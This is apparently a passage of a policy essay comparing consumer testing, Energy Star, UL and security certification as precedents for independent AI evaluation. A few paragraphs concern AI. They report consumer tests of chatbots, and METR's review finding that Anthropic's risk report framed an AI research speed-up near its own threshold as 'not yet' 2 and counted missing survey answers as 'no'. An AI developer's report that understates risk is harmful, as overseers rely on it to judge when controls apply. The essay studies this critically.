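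The West German government set up Stiftung Warentest and barred it from selling advertisements. In return, it paid the foundation a yearly sum, which the accounts still describe as compensation. The government also built up an endowment for the foundation, which stood at €180 million by the end of 2022. The last yearly grant was €490,000 in 2023, so the government can no longer threaten to stop paying.

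The foundation relies on its endowment. In 2023 it spent €3.1 million more than it earned from its publications, seals and grant, and only investment returns gave it a surplus. Stahl and Strausz defended outside support for consumer magazines by arguing that a subsidy lets buyers check products more often. At the foundation, the subsidy pays for about a tenth of the work.

The state still appoints all seven members of the board that hires and supervises the foundation's director, and the board's chair in 2023 was the head of a federal agency. The state also appoints an advisory council that can propose tests and object to planned ones. The council has six seats each for consumer groups, industry and neutral experts. These appointments could matter when the foundation rates something in which the state has an interest, such as the services of Deutsche Telekom, which the state partly owns.

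### Seals, commissions and free riders

Manufacturers whose products do well usually want to say so on the box. Until 2013 German companies could use the foundation's logo for free, and some put it on products it had never tested. They now need a licence, which costs from €11,300 for a year of ordinary advertising to €65,200 for three years including television and cinema. A separate nonprofit company, RAL, sells the licences and looks for misuse, and it objected to 450 advertisements in 2023. Which? also charges companies that want to advertise its endorsements, such as "Best Buy".

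The licence fee comes from the rated firm, and only after a good grade. But unlike a bond issuer, the manufacturer can't escape a bad grade by declining to pay. One more licence is also worth very little to an organization with an income of €64 million. The danger is that grading becomes more generous overall, because a test in which every product fails brings in no licence fees.

The strength of that temptation depends partly on how much reader income a publisher would have to lose to cancel the gain from softer grading. If softer grading doubled the foundation's licence income, it would gain €5.7 million, and losing 11% of its sales to readers would cancel that gain. If Which? somehow doubled its non-subscription income, it would have to lose about 35% of its subscriptions to cancel the gain. Readers would leave over softer grades only if they noticed them.

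The foundation also retests products that carry its seal, aiming for a number equal to about 10% of the year's contracts. In 2023 it retested 72 products and found no changes worth objecting to. In 2022 one product lost its licence. These retests resemble Gujarat's back-checks, but they show whether the manufacturer has made the product worse since the test and were not designed to show whether the first grade was right.

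Sales commissions are harder to defend. A website earns one when a reader follows its link to a shop and buys something. At 3%, a £900 washing machine earns the site £27, a £300 one earns £9, and advice to keep the old machine earns nothing. Stiftung Warentest found no cross-trainer convincing in 2022, and a year later it recommended only two exercise bikes, both with reservations. A publisher that depended on commissions would have had little reason to run either test.

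Which? reported strong growth in commissions from retailers, switching services and partnerships with financial firms. It has adopted principles meant to keep such partnerships independent and transparent and to put consumers first. It also has a conflict of interest that could bias it against Apple, whose phones it reviews. It is suing the company for £3 billion on behalf of customers, alleging that Apple gave them no real choice of online storage. A low grade for an iPhone would therefore invite suspicion, even if the phone's faults were well documented.

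These organizations are looking for other income because fewer people subscribe. Membership of Which? fell by 4.1% in each of the last two years, to about 500,000, and Consumer Reports lost about 5% of its members in the year to May 2025. Consumer Reports' *Financial Statements 2023* (2023) puts its sales at $223.3 million in the year to May 2022, and three years later they had fallen to $208.3 million. After an operating loss of $17.5 million in 2024, it cut costs and roughly broke even. Stiftung Warentest's main magazine sold 438,000 copies an issue in 2014 and 312,000 in 2023, though website sales more than doubled.

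Test grades are as easy to copy as bond ratings were once photocopiers became common. In 2023, the German news agency dpa alone sent out more than 140 reports on Stiftung Warentest's tests. The foundation encourages this because its purpose is to inform the public, and 96% of Germans know its name. But someone has to pay for the laboratory, and the fee for licensing the foundation's seal can be seen as a charge on manufacturers, the free riders who profit most.

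AI is making the problem worse. Which? says people's use of AI has significantly changed how they find reviews, and it expects the shift to continue. Almost 70% of visits to Stiftung Warentest's website come from unpaid search results. If a chatbot tells readers which vacuum cleaner is best, they have no need to visit the site or subscribe.

### Sharing the cost of a test

Consumer organizations in different countries can share a test without competing for the same readers. Many do so through International Consumer Research and Testing (ICRT), an association of consumer groups that test products. If a phone costs €3,000 to test and six members split the bill, each pays €500, so the same budget covers six times as many phones.

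In 2023, Stiftung Warentest took part in joint tests of phones, televisions, headphones, routers, child car seats and refrigerators. Some of these programmes run continuously and cover more than 100 products a year. The foundation adds results to its website soon after each test. Heat pumps are expensive and awkward to move, so the foundation could test them only as part of a European project.

Sharing test results makes magazines' reviews less independent. If six magazines publish the same laboratory's measurements, a shopper who compares them sees only one laboratory's findings, and any mistake it makes appears in all six. When testers work separately, readers can at least see where they disagree. In 2023 many readers asked Stiftung Warentest whom to trust after its butter grades differed sharply from those of *Öko-Test*, a rival German magazine. The two had judged traces of mineral oil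 differently. The disagreement confused shoppers, but it showed them that the judgment was open to dispute.

### Errors and lawsuits

Consumer Reports made its worst known mistake in January 2007, when it reported that 10 of 12 infant car seats had failed its crash tests. It had meant to simulate a car being struck from the side at 38 miles per hour. The federal road safety agency repeated the tests and found that the outside laboratory that ran them had simulated a crash at more than 70. A stationary car hit by another of equal weight picks up only about half the other car's speed, so a test rig that changes the seat's speed by the full 38 miles per hour simulates a much more violent collision.

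The magazine withdrew the report within two weeks, apologised, and asked outside experts to find out what had gone wrong. It published their account and promised to consult more specialists when designing unusual tests. It recovered well, but parents had spent two weeks worrying about seats that worked. Somebody should have repeated the test before publication, because 10 failures among 12 seats that had all met the federal standard was an extreme result. In this case a government agency had the equipment and authority to repeat the test, but few readers of a rating can count on such a check.

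Manufacturers have also taken testers to court. In 1970 Consumer Reports wrote that music from a Bose loudspeaker seemed to wander "about the room". Bose sued the magazine's publisher, which was then called Consumers Union. The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers and that the reviewer must have known this, and awarded Bose about $115,000.

An appeals court reversed the decision, and in 1984 the US Supreme Court sided with the magazine. Bose had to show "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Court held that appeals judges must examine the evidence of actual malice themselves, and that a clumsy description of a real impression did not prove it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that this standard from libel law also covered criticism of products. American testers therefore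 have strong protection for honest mistakes, but it took 14 years to establish in a dispute over two or three words.

Suzuki's case was more uncomfortable. In 1988 Consumer Reports rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "not acceptable" because it tipped up in a sudden swerve. Suzuki sued in 1996, pointing out that the Samurai had completed the usual course without tipping and that the testers had then changed the course. The magazine replied that it had done so to reproduce a tip that one of its staff had experienced.

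Both accounts fit the same sequence of events. A tester who suspects a defect should look harder for it, but one who keeps changing the test will eventually make the product fail. In 2002 an appeals court ruled that a jury could reasonably find the test was rigged, which allowed the case to proceed towards trial. The parties settled in 2004 without payment. Consumers Union stood by its rating, but said its remark that the Samurai rolled over easily in turns applied only to the severe turns on its test course.

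German courts look more at how a tester worked. In 1975, in a case brought by a maker of ski bindings, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a comparative test is generally lawful if the tester is neutral and competent and honestly tries to be objective. The methods and conclusions must be defensible, but they don't have to be the only possible ones, so a manufacturer that merely prefers another method will usually lose. BDI, the German industry federation, wrote in a guide for companies that no court had ordered Stiftung Warentest to pay damages in a final judgment.

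False statements of fact get less protection, as Stiftung Warentest learned in a dispute with Ritter Sport. In late 2013 the foundation graded the company's whole-hazelnut chocolate "poor" because the label described piperonal, a vanilla-like flavouring, as natural. The foundation had found piperonal in the chocolate but had not tested how it was made. It inferred that the piperonal must be synthetic because it did not believe a natural source could supply enough. Ritter Sport's supplier insisted that it was natural.

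A Munich court banned the foundation from repeating the claim, and the appeals court upheld the ban in September 2014, because readers would have thought the laboratory had proved what the foundation had only deduced. Three months later the same appeals court issued an order over an investment warning list, according to LHR, the law firm that brought the case. The list had wrongly stated that prosecutors were investigating the people behind a company.

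The dispute over the Maxi-Cosi child seats turned out differently. The foundation had measured the suspected carcinogen in three samples of a seat at levels well above the limit it was using, and in 2023 the Munich courts refused to stop publication. Other measurements are harder to defend. A manufacturer of wool quilts claimed that its product had shrunk because the foundation ignored the washing instructions, and years later a court-appointed expert still hadn't settled the matter.

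The foundation's most serious legal defeat concerned a Pyrexx smoke alarm that it graded "poor" in its January 2021 issue. Pyrexx failed to get a quick injunction and sued. A court-appointed expert and others consulted by the foundation concluded that the test conditions had put the alarm at a disadvantage. The foundation withdrew the grade in February 2024. In April 2026 the Frankfurt appeals court held the foundation liable in principle for the consequences, as taz reported. Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026) describes the damage to Pyrexx as lost revenue and a massive loss of confidence.

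Liability for faulty tests pushes testers towards generous grades. A manufacturer can sue for millions over an undeserved "poor", but one that receives an undeserved "good" will buy a seal. Shoppers misled by the generous grade will rarely know, and would struggle to prove a loss. The more a tester fears lawsuits, the more it gains by giving doubtful products the benefit of the doubt. A rule that protects careful testers even when they are wrong limits this pressure. The drawback is that some manufacturers may go uncompensated for business they lost through a faulty test, when it is hard to object to compensating them.

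### Buying an AI product

Consumer organizations have started to test AI as they test household appliances. In March 2025 Consumer Reports examined six products that imitate a person's voice. With four of them, its researchers could clone a voice from a public recording without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. These companies only asked users to confirm that they had permission. In November 2025 Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools. Perplexity came first with 71% and Meta AI last with 55%, while ChatGPT got 64%. In one question, Which? deliberately overstated the yearly limit on a tax-free savings account, and neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the mistake.

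Differences of a few points in the second test mean little. If each answer either passed or failed, a tool with a true score of 70% would typically score about 7 points above or below that on 40 questions. Developers have also since replaced the models behind these tools. Both tests are still useful to ordinary users, and neither organization needed a developer's consent, because anyone can open an account.

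A tester who buys an account with an AI developer has less control over the product than one who buys a kettle, because the developer runs the model on its own computers, can change it overnight, and may close an account that sends suspicious requests. Carmakers also change products after selling them. In May 2018 Consumer Reports refused to recommend Tesla's Model 3 because of its long stopping distance. Tesla sent new braking software to its cars over the air, the magazine measured a stop almost 20 feet shorter, and it recommended the car about a week after refusing to. The update was good for drivers, but it made the first rating out of date within days.

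Nobody can buy an unreleased AI model, so the developer knows who is testing it and can set conditions or refuse. Even an evaluator with $200 million a year from subscribers would have no right to test it. Consumer Reports has the same problem with new cars. It sometimes pays the manufacturer to borrow one so that it can publish early impressions, but it doesn't give a rating until it can buy its own. Waiting works for cars because a late rating still helps most buyers, but a warning about a dangerous AI model may come too late if evaluators wait for its release.

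Readers also pay mainly for advice that helps them personally. A subscriber might pay to learn which chatbot is best for tax questions. But few individuals would pay for a test of whether a model could attack a power grid, because it protects everyone, including people who never subscribe. Such testing is also expensive. Stiftung Warentest spent €7.3 million on outside testing across all subjects in 2023. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single deep audit of an AI company would cost $1 million or more, which is at least about an eighth of that amount. A foundation or a state would have to fund this work instead of readers, and it would still need either the developer's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary.

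## Manufacturers' own declarations and third-party certification: Energy Star and UL

Consumer magazines can test only a fraction of the products on sale. For the rest, shoppers rely on labels, and the cheapest way to run a label is to let manufacturers decide whether their own products qualify. Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, mostly worked this way from 1992 until the end of 2010. UL, which certifies that products are safe, has sent inspectors into factories for more than a century.

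### Energy Star before 2011

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star for computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy later joined in running it. By 2009 more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers qualified. To qualify, a model generally had to be 10% to 25% more efficient than federal law required.

To get the Energy Star label, a manufacturer signed a partnership agreement and sent in a form stating how much energy its product used. The form was enough for a refrigerator. Makers of compact fluorescent bulbs also had to supply test results from an accredited outside laboratory, but most categories did not require this.

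The Energy Star label was worth a lot of money because federal agencies had to buy efficient products, many of them from the Energy Star list, and states were about to hand out nearly $300 million in rebates for labelled appliances. Government rules had similarly made high bond ratings valuable.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested what Energy Star's reviewers would accept. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturers using only websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, without a phone call or a visit, and could download the label before Energy Star had approved any of their products.

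The investigators then applied for Energy Star certification for 20 products that didn't exist. One was a clock radio that ran on gasoline. The form gave its size as 18 by 15 by 10 inches, about that of a small generator, and described it as "surprisingly quiet". An automated system accepted the energy figures as plausible, and EPA officials later agreed that probably nobody had read the description. The programme also approved an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. It approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. When the investigators claimed that their dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on the programme's list, a reviewer asked whether the figure was right, but accepted an email saying that it was.

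The results depended heavily on whether the product category required an outside check:

| Invented products | Approved | Rejected | No answer by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 with no outside check required | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 with an outside check required | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Requiring an outside test does little good if nobody contacts the tester. Reviewers contacted the laboratory that had supposedly tested a ventilating fan, and rejected the fan because the laboratory had never heard of it. They rejected a light bulb because it lacked the required laboratory's certification. The investigators left the space for the air cleaner's UL file number blank, but it was approved because the reviewer took their word that it met the standard.

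GAO measured how easily a fraudulent product could get the label, not how many had. The EPA responded that 98% of products had met the requirements in its inspector general's tests. The two findings are compatible because established manufacturers have brands to protect and competitors who test their products, while an invented company has neither. But the programme had no way to keep out a company with nothing to lose, and two of GAO's fake firms received inquiries from real buyers who had found them on the Energy Star website.

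### The appliances that broke the rules

Competitors' complaints led the Department of Energy to question how LG tested some of its refrigerators. LG and the department agreed on a testing method in 2008, but then disagreed about its terms. The department ordered LG to remove the Energy Star label from some models by January 2010, and the dispute went to court.

That month Haier settled an investigation into four freezer models that used more electricity than it had reported. Haier blamed a defective part and agreed to repair the freezers in customers' homes for free. According to GAO, this was the first time the department had used such a settlement to enforce federal efficiency standards, although Energy Star was almost 18 years old by then.

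Officials also believed that the threat of prosecution deterred false claims. Some application forms warned that lying to the government was a crime, but they cited the wrong part of the US Code, and the partnership agreements contained no warning.

### Outside certification from 2011

The EPA announced in December 2009, before GAO published its findings, that it would move to outside testing. Since January 2011, manufacturers have needed test results from an EPA-recognized laboratory and approval from an EPA-recognized certification body before they can label a new model. They can still use their own laboratories under a certification body's supervision.

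Every year, each certification body must also retest at least 10% of the models it has certified, using samples from shops or warehouses. The EPA can remove the label from a model that fails and publish the model's name.

If certification bodies choose 10% of models at random each year, a mislabelled refrigerator that stays on sale for three years has only a 27% chance of being retested. A manufacturer that mislabels five models has a 41% chance that at least one is retested in the first year. Certification bodies can raise these odds by also picking models that have attracted complaints, but the failure rate among retested models then overstates the share of all labels that are false.

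The manufacturer chooses and pays the certification body, just as a bond issuer chooses and pays its rating agency. The certifier has much less room to be generous than a rating agency, because it compares a measurement with a published limit and any competent laboratory can repeat the measurement. But the body that retests a model is usually the one that certified it, so a failure may reflect badly on its own work. The colleges that checked auditors in Gujarat had no such conflict of interest. The Department of Energy has tested some appliances itself, which partly addresses the problem.

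Outside certification doesn't fix a flawed test either. Before the change, Consumer Reports and the Energy Department's inspector general had found that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate a product's test results, much as Volkswagen did with its cars.

Manufacturers objected to the expense and the delay. If testing and certifying a model costs $5,000, that adds 5 cents to the price of a refrigerator that sells 100,000 units, but $10 to the price of a commercial oven that sells 500. Electronics companies complained most about delay, since their models may be on sale for only a few months. Congress considered a bill in 2015 and 2016 that would have let electronics makers go back to certifying themselves after at least 18 months of full compliance. It never became law, but the idea was reasonable as long as the retests continued, because a company would then have risked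 losing a valuable privilege.

### Energy Star in 2026

The Trump administration tried to end the programme in 2025. Congress instead required the EPA to spend at least $33 million on it in the 2026 fiscal year. The president signed that law on January 23, according to Facilities Dive. In March the EPA handed the lead role to the Department of Energy. At a hearing, a congressman pointed out that the department's 2027 budget request had no line for the programme (Utility Dive, *Congress presses DOE's Wright on Energy Star, permitting reform*, 2026). A House committee again proposed about $33 million, but the money would still go through the EPA (ASME, *Congress Considers Future of ENERGY STAR as DOE Transition Begins*). *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) reports that the two agencies finalized their transition plan by early September.

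Manufacturers' fees pay for the tests, but the government decides which laboratories and certifiers qualify and what happens to a product that fails. The government's work costs little compared with the testing, and it is the part that a budget fight puts at risk.

### UL and the insurers

UL's first funders were the people who used its test results. William Henry Merrill, an engineer who inspected electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, opened a testing laboratory the next year with backing from fire insurers. Electric light was new and often badly wired, and insurers paid for the fires. They needed to know which products were dangerous and lost money if a test was too lenient.

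Manufacturers soon wanted the laboratory's approval because insurers, city inspectors and shops asked for it. UL charged manufacturers for tests and labels, and within a few decades these fees had replaced the insurers' subsidy. Bond raters also began charging the issuers they rated in the 1970s, but the people who relied on UL's labels stayed closely involved. An insurer that noticed fires in certified toasters had the claims to prove it and a strong reason to complain. UL's testing business, UL Solutions, has had public shareholders since 2024, which puts new pressure on it to make a profit.

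UL also keeps checking products after certifying them, because testing one sample gives little evidence about units made much later. Its inspectors visit factories without notice, typically about four times a year, and compare the products being made with a written description of the one that passed. They may take samples back to the laboratory. If a manufacturer has switched to a cheaper plastic, for example, it must fix the problem or take the UL mark off the affected goods.

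The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, requires outside certification for many kinds of equipment. Its early rules named two laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual, but since 1988 any laboratory has been able to apply for recognition. A laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers and users of the products it tests. OSHA recognizes each laboratory only for particular standards and audits it afterwards. About twenty laboratories now compete, often testing against standards that UL wrote.

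This competition could still encourage leniency, as it did among New York's vehicle inspectors. But all the laboratories must apply the same written standard, and a laboratory that loses OSHA's recognition can no longer sell the certificates employers need. Rating agencies also had official recognition after 1975, but no regulator checked their work against a common standard.

### When a maker's word is enough

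The European Union lets manufacturers of most household electrical goods declare their own products safe, and relies on national authorities to find unsafe ones. In 2010, OSHA declined to accept such declarations for workplace equipment. Either choice can be sensible, depending on how likely a false declaration is to be discovered and what happens when it is.

If a false efficiency label is worth $20 on each of 100,000 refrigerators, the manufacturer gains $2 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty must exceed $20 million to make the lie unprofitable. A penalty equal to the gain would deter a manufacturer only if discovery were certain. Haier's free repairs were a fair remedy for a defective part but would have been far too weak a punishment for deliberate cheating.

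False labels are more likely to be discovered when retesting is cheap. Competitors also make discovery more likely, because they have the equipment to test a refrigerator and lose sales to one with a false label. But they have little reason to complain about a rule that makes all their products look better. Consumer Reports criticized Energy Star in 2008 for lax standards and outdated test methods, which no manufacturer had much interest in tightening.

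The harm done before anyone notices a problem also matters. A manufacturer can compensate a shopper for the extra she paid for electricity because her freezer was mislabelled. Nobody can compensate for a fatal fire, so the case for checking a heater before it goes on sale is much stronger.

### Developers' reports on their own models

An AI developer's safety report is mostly self-certification. The developer examines its own models and often judges them against a threshold it set itself, whereas refrigerator makers had to meet a limit set by the government.

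Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that AI will automate AI research. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That number matters because of a threshold in the company's own safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when capabilities improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

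METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

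Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the measurement was too imprecise for a margin of 1.5% to mean anything. When METR later estimated the speed-up from benchmark scores up to October, it got about 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 from uncertainty in the scores alone. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader of the statement would reasonably have thought that the threshold was still some way off.

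METR (2026) had found a simpler problem in Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said the report didn't adequately support it.

Self-certification is fairly safe for the benchmark scores of released models, because a competitor can rerun the test within days and has an incentive to publicize a lower result. But competitors can't run an unreleased model or see how quickly a company's research is moving. METR needed eleven weeks of access to records and staff to form its October estimate, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not show readers most of the evidence METR had found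 most informative.

Even METR relied on information from the company and did not try the unreleased models itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make this dependence visible. Auditors mostly take the company's information as given at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues judge that nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

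The penalty for a misleading claim may also matter. Cotra reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in the autumn, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies that mislead investors in these filings can face expensive lawsuits, so they have a good reason to mention a risk early. But the filing came more than two months after the risk report, so the stronger wording may just reflect faster progress.

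## Security evaluation by vendor-paid laboratories: Common Criteria and FIPS 140

Governments and banks that buy firewalls or encryption chips usually want more than the maker's word that they are secure. Since the 1990s, two certification schemes have provided an outside opinion. Common Criteria, an international standard, covers almost any product with security functions, from smartcards to printers. FIPS 140, a US government standard, covers the part of a product that encrypts data and holds the keys. In both schemes, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work. Many of these products are software, which vendors keep changing after the sale, so they are a closer precedent for AI than kettles and refrigerators.

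### How a product gets its certificate

The American government first did this testing itself. From 1985 to 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated computer systems at taxpayers' expense for the agencies that would use them. Anderson (2020) recalls in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, that an evaluation could take two or three years and that the approved products were always obsolete. European governments let vendors arrange and pay for evaluations, and Common Criteria adopted this approach in the mid-1990s. As at UL and the credit rating agencies, payment shifted from the people who relied on the rating to the firm that wanted it.

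A company that wants a Common Criteria certificate for a firewall first writes a document called a Security Target, which sets out what the laboratory will examine, which attacks the firewall should withstand and what the company assumes about the firewall's surroundings. It also assembles evidence, such as design documents. Laboratory officials quoted in GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review of the American scheme, said this paperwork took vendors about six months on average.

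The company then picks an accredited laboratory and negotiates a price. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the laboratory checks the evidence against the Security Target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A government body reviews the laboratory's results and issues the certificate. In the United States, this body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA manages. Other countries in the scheme recognise the certificate, so the company doesn't have to repeat the process in each one.

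FIPS 140 gives the vendor less discretion than Common Criteria does, because the standard lists what every cryptographic module (the hardware or software that does the encryption) must do. The vendor still decides which parts of the product count as the module. After the laboratory has tested the module, a joint programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the report and validates the module.

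Certification under these schemes takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to *sec-certs*, a study of certificate data by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023). Anderson says that a start-up wanting to sell specialised hardware for guarding cryptographic keys needs several million euros and several years to get it certified.

### What an assurance level measures

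Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels. EAL1 only requires the laboratory to test that the security functions work, while EAL7 requires thorough testing and a formally verified design. The level describes how rigorously the laboratory checked the vendor's claims, but not how much the vendor claimed.

The evaluation of one certified network camera treated its network connection as trustworthy, on the ground that "attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". The laboratory therefore probably never tested the connection, which is where most buyers would expect an attack. Janovsky and colleagues also cite an analysis of a version of Windows certified at EAL4, whose evaluation assumed well-managed users with no hostile intentions. Even a more rigorous evaluation under that assumption would not have shown buyers how well Windows resists hostile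 users.

FIPS 140 has four levels, with a large gap between the third and fourth. Anderson writes that a vendor can reach level 3 by encasing the circuit in epoxy, which an attacker can sometimes scrape off with a knife, but that very few devices have ever reached level 4. Many vendors therefore aim for what the industry calls "level 3.5", which isn't in the standard. The scheme also barely covers the applications that run on a device. Some devices certified at the highest levels run banking software with well-known weaknesses, because the banks' own standards require it for compatibility with older systems.

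GAO reported that vendors in the American scheme could narrow the scope even after the laboratory had found a problem, by removing the flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. Suppose a product has ten security features and the laboratory has an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw in each. The chance that all ten pass is only 11%, but a vendor that may drop up to two features has a 68% chance of getting a certificate without fixing anything. This works like rating shopping, except that the vendor discards unfavourable findings from one laboratory instead of unfavourable opinions from several raters.

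### Looking for an easy laboratory

Vendors can shop for laboratories too. Anderson writes that once European vendors were arranging their own evaluations, they looked for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. In theory a laboratory that cut corners could lose its licence, but Anderson says that never happened.

Countries also differ in how strict their evaluations are. In Anderson's account, Germany has a reputation for being almost impossibly strict, the Netherlands is in the middle, and Spain and Hungary let their laboratories go easy on vendors. An evaluation in Germany may cost three times as much as one in Hungary. Since governments recognise each other's certificates, a vendor can go where the evaluation is easiest, and officials can't complain publicly without offending an ally.

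Anderson has worked on evaluations and knows the industry well, but he gives no figures on how often each laboratory or country passes a product. The accusation is plausible, since New York's vehicle inspectors were also more lenient when customers could easily go elsewhere. But economists could analyse millions of the inspectors' test results, while security laboratories keep most of theirs confidential.

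GAO ran into the same obstacle. Officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, which suggests that the work did some good. But NIAP had never measured its effectiveness. The laboratories had records of what they found and what vendors fixed, but NIAP hadn't collected them because the laboratories had signed non-disclosure agreements with vendors. GAO recommended collecting at least summary figures.

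Government review should catch a lax laboratory, but NIAP was short of reviewers. It lost about ten of them in the 2005 fiscal year, and a replacement took one to two years to train. Meanwhile, the number of products under evaluation grew from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in early 2006.

Buyers did little to encourage rigour either. Jackson (2007) reported in *The Common Criteria* that American agencies found it fairly easy to evade the general requirement to buy evaluated products. Vendors gained little from a certificate if their competitors had none, and those that wanted one could settle for the cheapest and lowest level.

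### Common profiles instead of levels

The American scheme eventually stopped letting vendors choose their own claims and level. A product now has to meet a protection profile, a standard list of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. Two firewalls certified against the same profile have therefore met the same requirements. The profile also specifies the tests, which gives a lenient laboratory less discretion.

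Other countries moved in the same direction in 2014. Members of the Common Criteria agreement had recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4, but they lowered the limit to EAL2 unless the product met a profile that governments and industry had developed together. The first of these collaborative profiles appeared in 2015.

Common profiles stop a single vendor from leaving out an awkward feature, but a whole industry can still leave it out. Anderson judges that vendors outside Europe have completely captured the process. Japanese companies, for example, sell certified fax machines that work like ordinary ones and don't encrypt faxes.

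Vendors can also make a profile too demanding. According to Anderson, smartcard makers have pushed for rules that would require makers of rival products to do their development on computers cut off from the internet. That is a serious burden for companies that rely on online tools, and Anderson thinks it is meant to be. So a strict requirement may not be there to benefit the buyer. Government buyers can write profiles themselves, as GAO pointed out, but they need experts who understand the products as well as the vendors do.

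### Certified chips with hidden flaws

The best-known failures involve the chips in smartcards, passports and security keys, which undergo some of the most demanding evaluations.

In 2017 researchers in the Czech Republic announced a flaw called ROCA in encryption software from the German chipmaker Infineon. The software generated keys for RSA, a method whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. It chose primes with a regular structure, and an attacker who knew that structure could work out the secret key from the public one. The researchers' page, CRoCS's *ROCA*, states that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria EAL5+.

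Evaluators had therefore missed it for at least five years. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a post by the security company RSA, defended Infineon by calling the mathematical error subtle and only recently discovered. But the researchers found it by studying large numbers of keys the chips had produced, without seeing Infineon's design. A laboratory could have run the same analysis if anyone had asked for it. However, Common Criteria explicitly excluded the strength of cryptographic methods, so the failure was due partly to the scope of the evaluation and partly to a lack of knowledge.

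The flaw that *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) revealed seven years later was harder to find. When an Infineon chip signs a message, it uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the chip's permanent key. One step of the signing process took slightly more or less time depending on the secret number. By holding a probe close to the chip for a few minutes, Roche could measure these timing differences from its electromagnetic emissions, and then needed about a day of computing to extract the key. This made it possible to copy a YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in to online accounts.

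Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability testing. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been under 2%. Each evaluation probably had a very small chance of finding the flaw, and the evaluations were probably not independent. Roche knew of no earlier published attack of this kind, and some experts considered the method safe. Janovsky and colleagues also note that the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product, so it may well overlook the same thing again.

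Lenient laboratories are a poor explanation for EUCLEAK, because nearly all the chips went through the German scheme, which has a reputation for strictness. Payment may still have mattered indirectly. Roche worked on the problem on and off for two years and gave up at one point, which a laboratory with a fixed fee and a deadline could hardly do. But a state-funded laboratory with the same budget would probably have missed the flaw too.

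In another case, called Minerva, the main problem arose where one certified product was built on another. A chip's software library offered secure functions and faster ones, and its public documents stated that the fast ones had no protection against certain attacks. A smartcard built on the chip apparently used the fast ones by mistake. The card was still certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, although its evaluators could have read the library's documents.

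### What the certificate data show

We can't judge how common failure is from famous cases. Janovsky and colleagues, from the same university as the ROCA researchers, collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and used software to match the certified products with a public American database of vulnerabilities. They found at least one known vulnerability in 362 of the products. The true number is probably higher, because they could match only 13% of certificates to database entries, and smartcard makers rarely report flaws there.

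About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product received its certificate, as one would expect of flaws nobody knew about during the evaluation. The other 41% were public beforehand. Some of those products may have included a fix, but the certification documents don't show which.

Products with higher assurance levels had almost as many known vulnerabilities as the rest, but theirs tended to be less severe. The correlation between level and average severity was −0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. More rigorous evaluation may have prevented the worst flaws, or companies that pay for it may write better software. The results exclude smartcards, which supply many of the highest-level certificates. They also count flaws in any part of a product, including parts outside the evaluation's scope, because a buyer would.

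### Patches, queues and expiry

A certificate covers one version of a product. If an evaluation takes nine months and the vendor issues a security patch every month, the certified version is nine patches behind when the certificate arrives. In GAO's survey, 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products said the products on the list weren't the most current versions.

A buyer who must use a certified product then has to choose between an old version with known flaws and a patched version without a certificate. The choice is especially awkward for American agencies because NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

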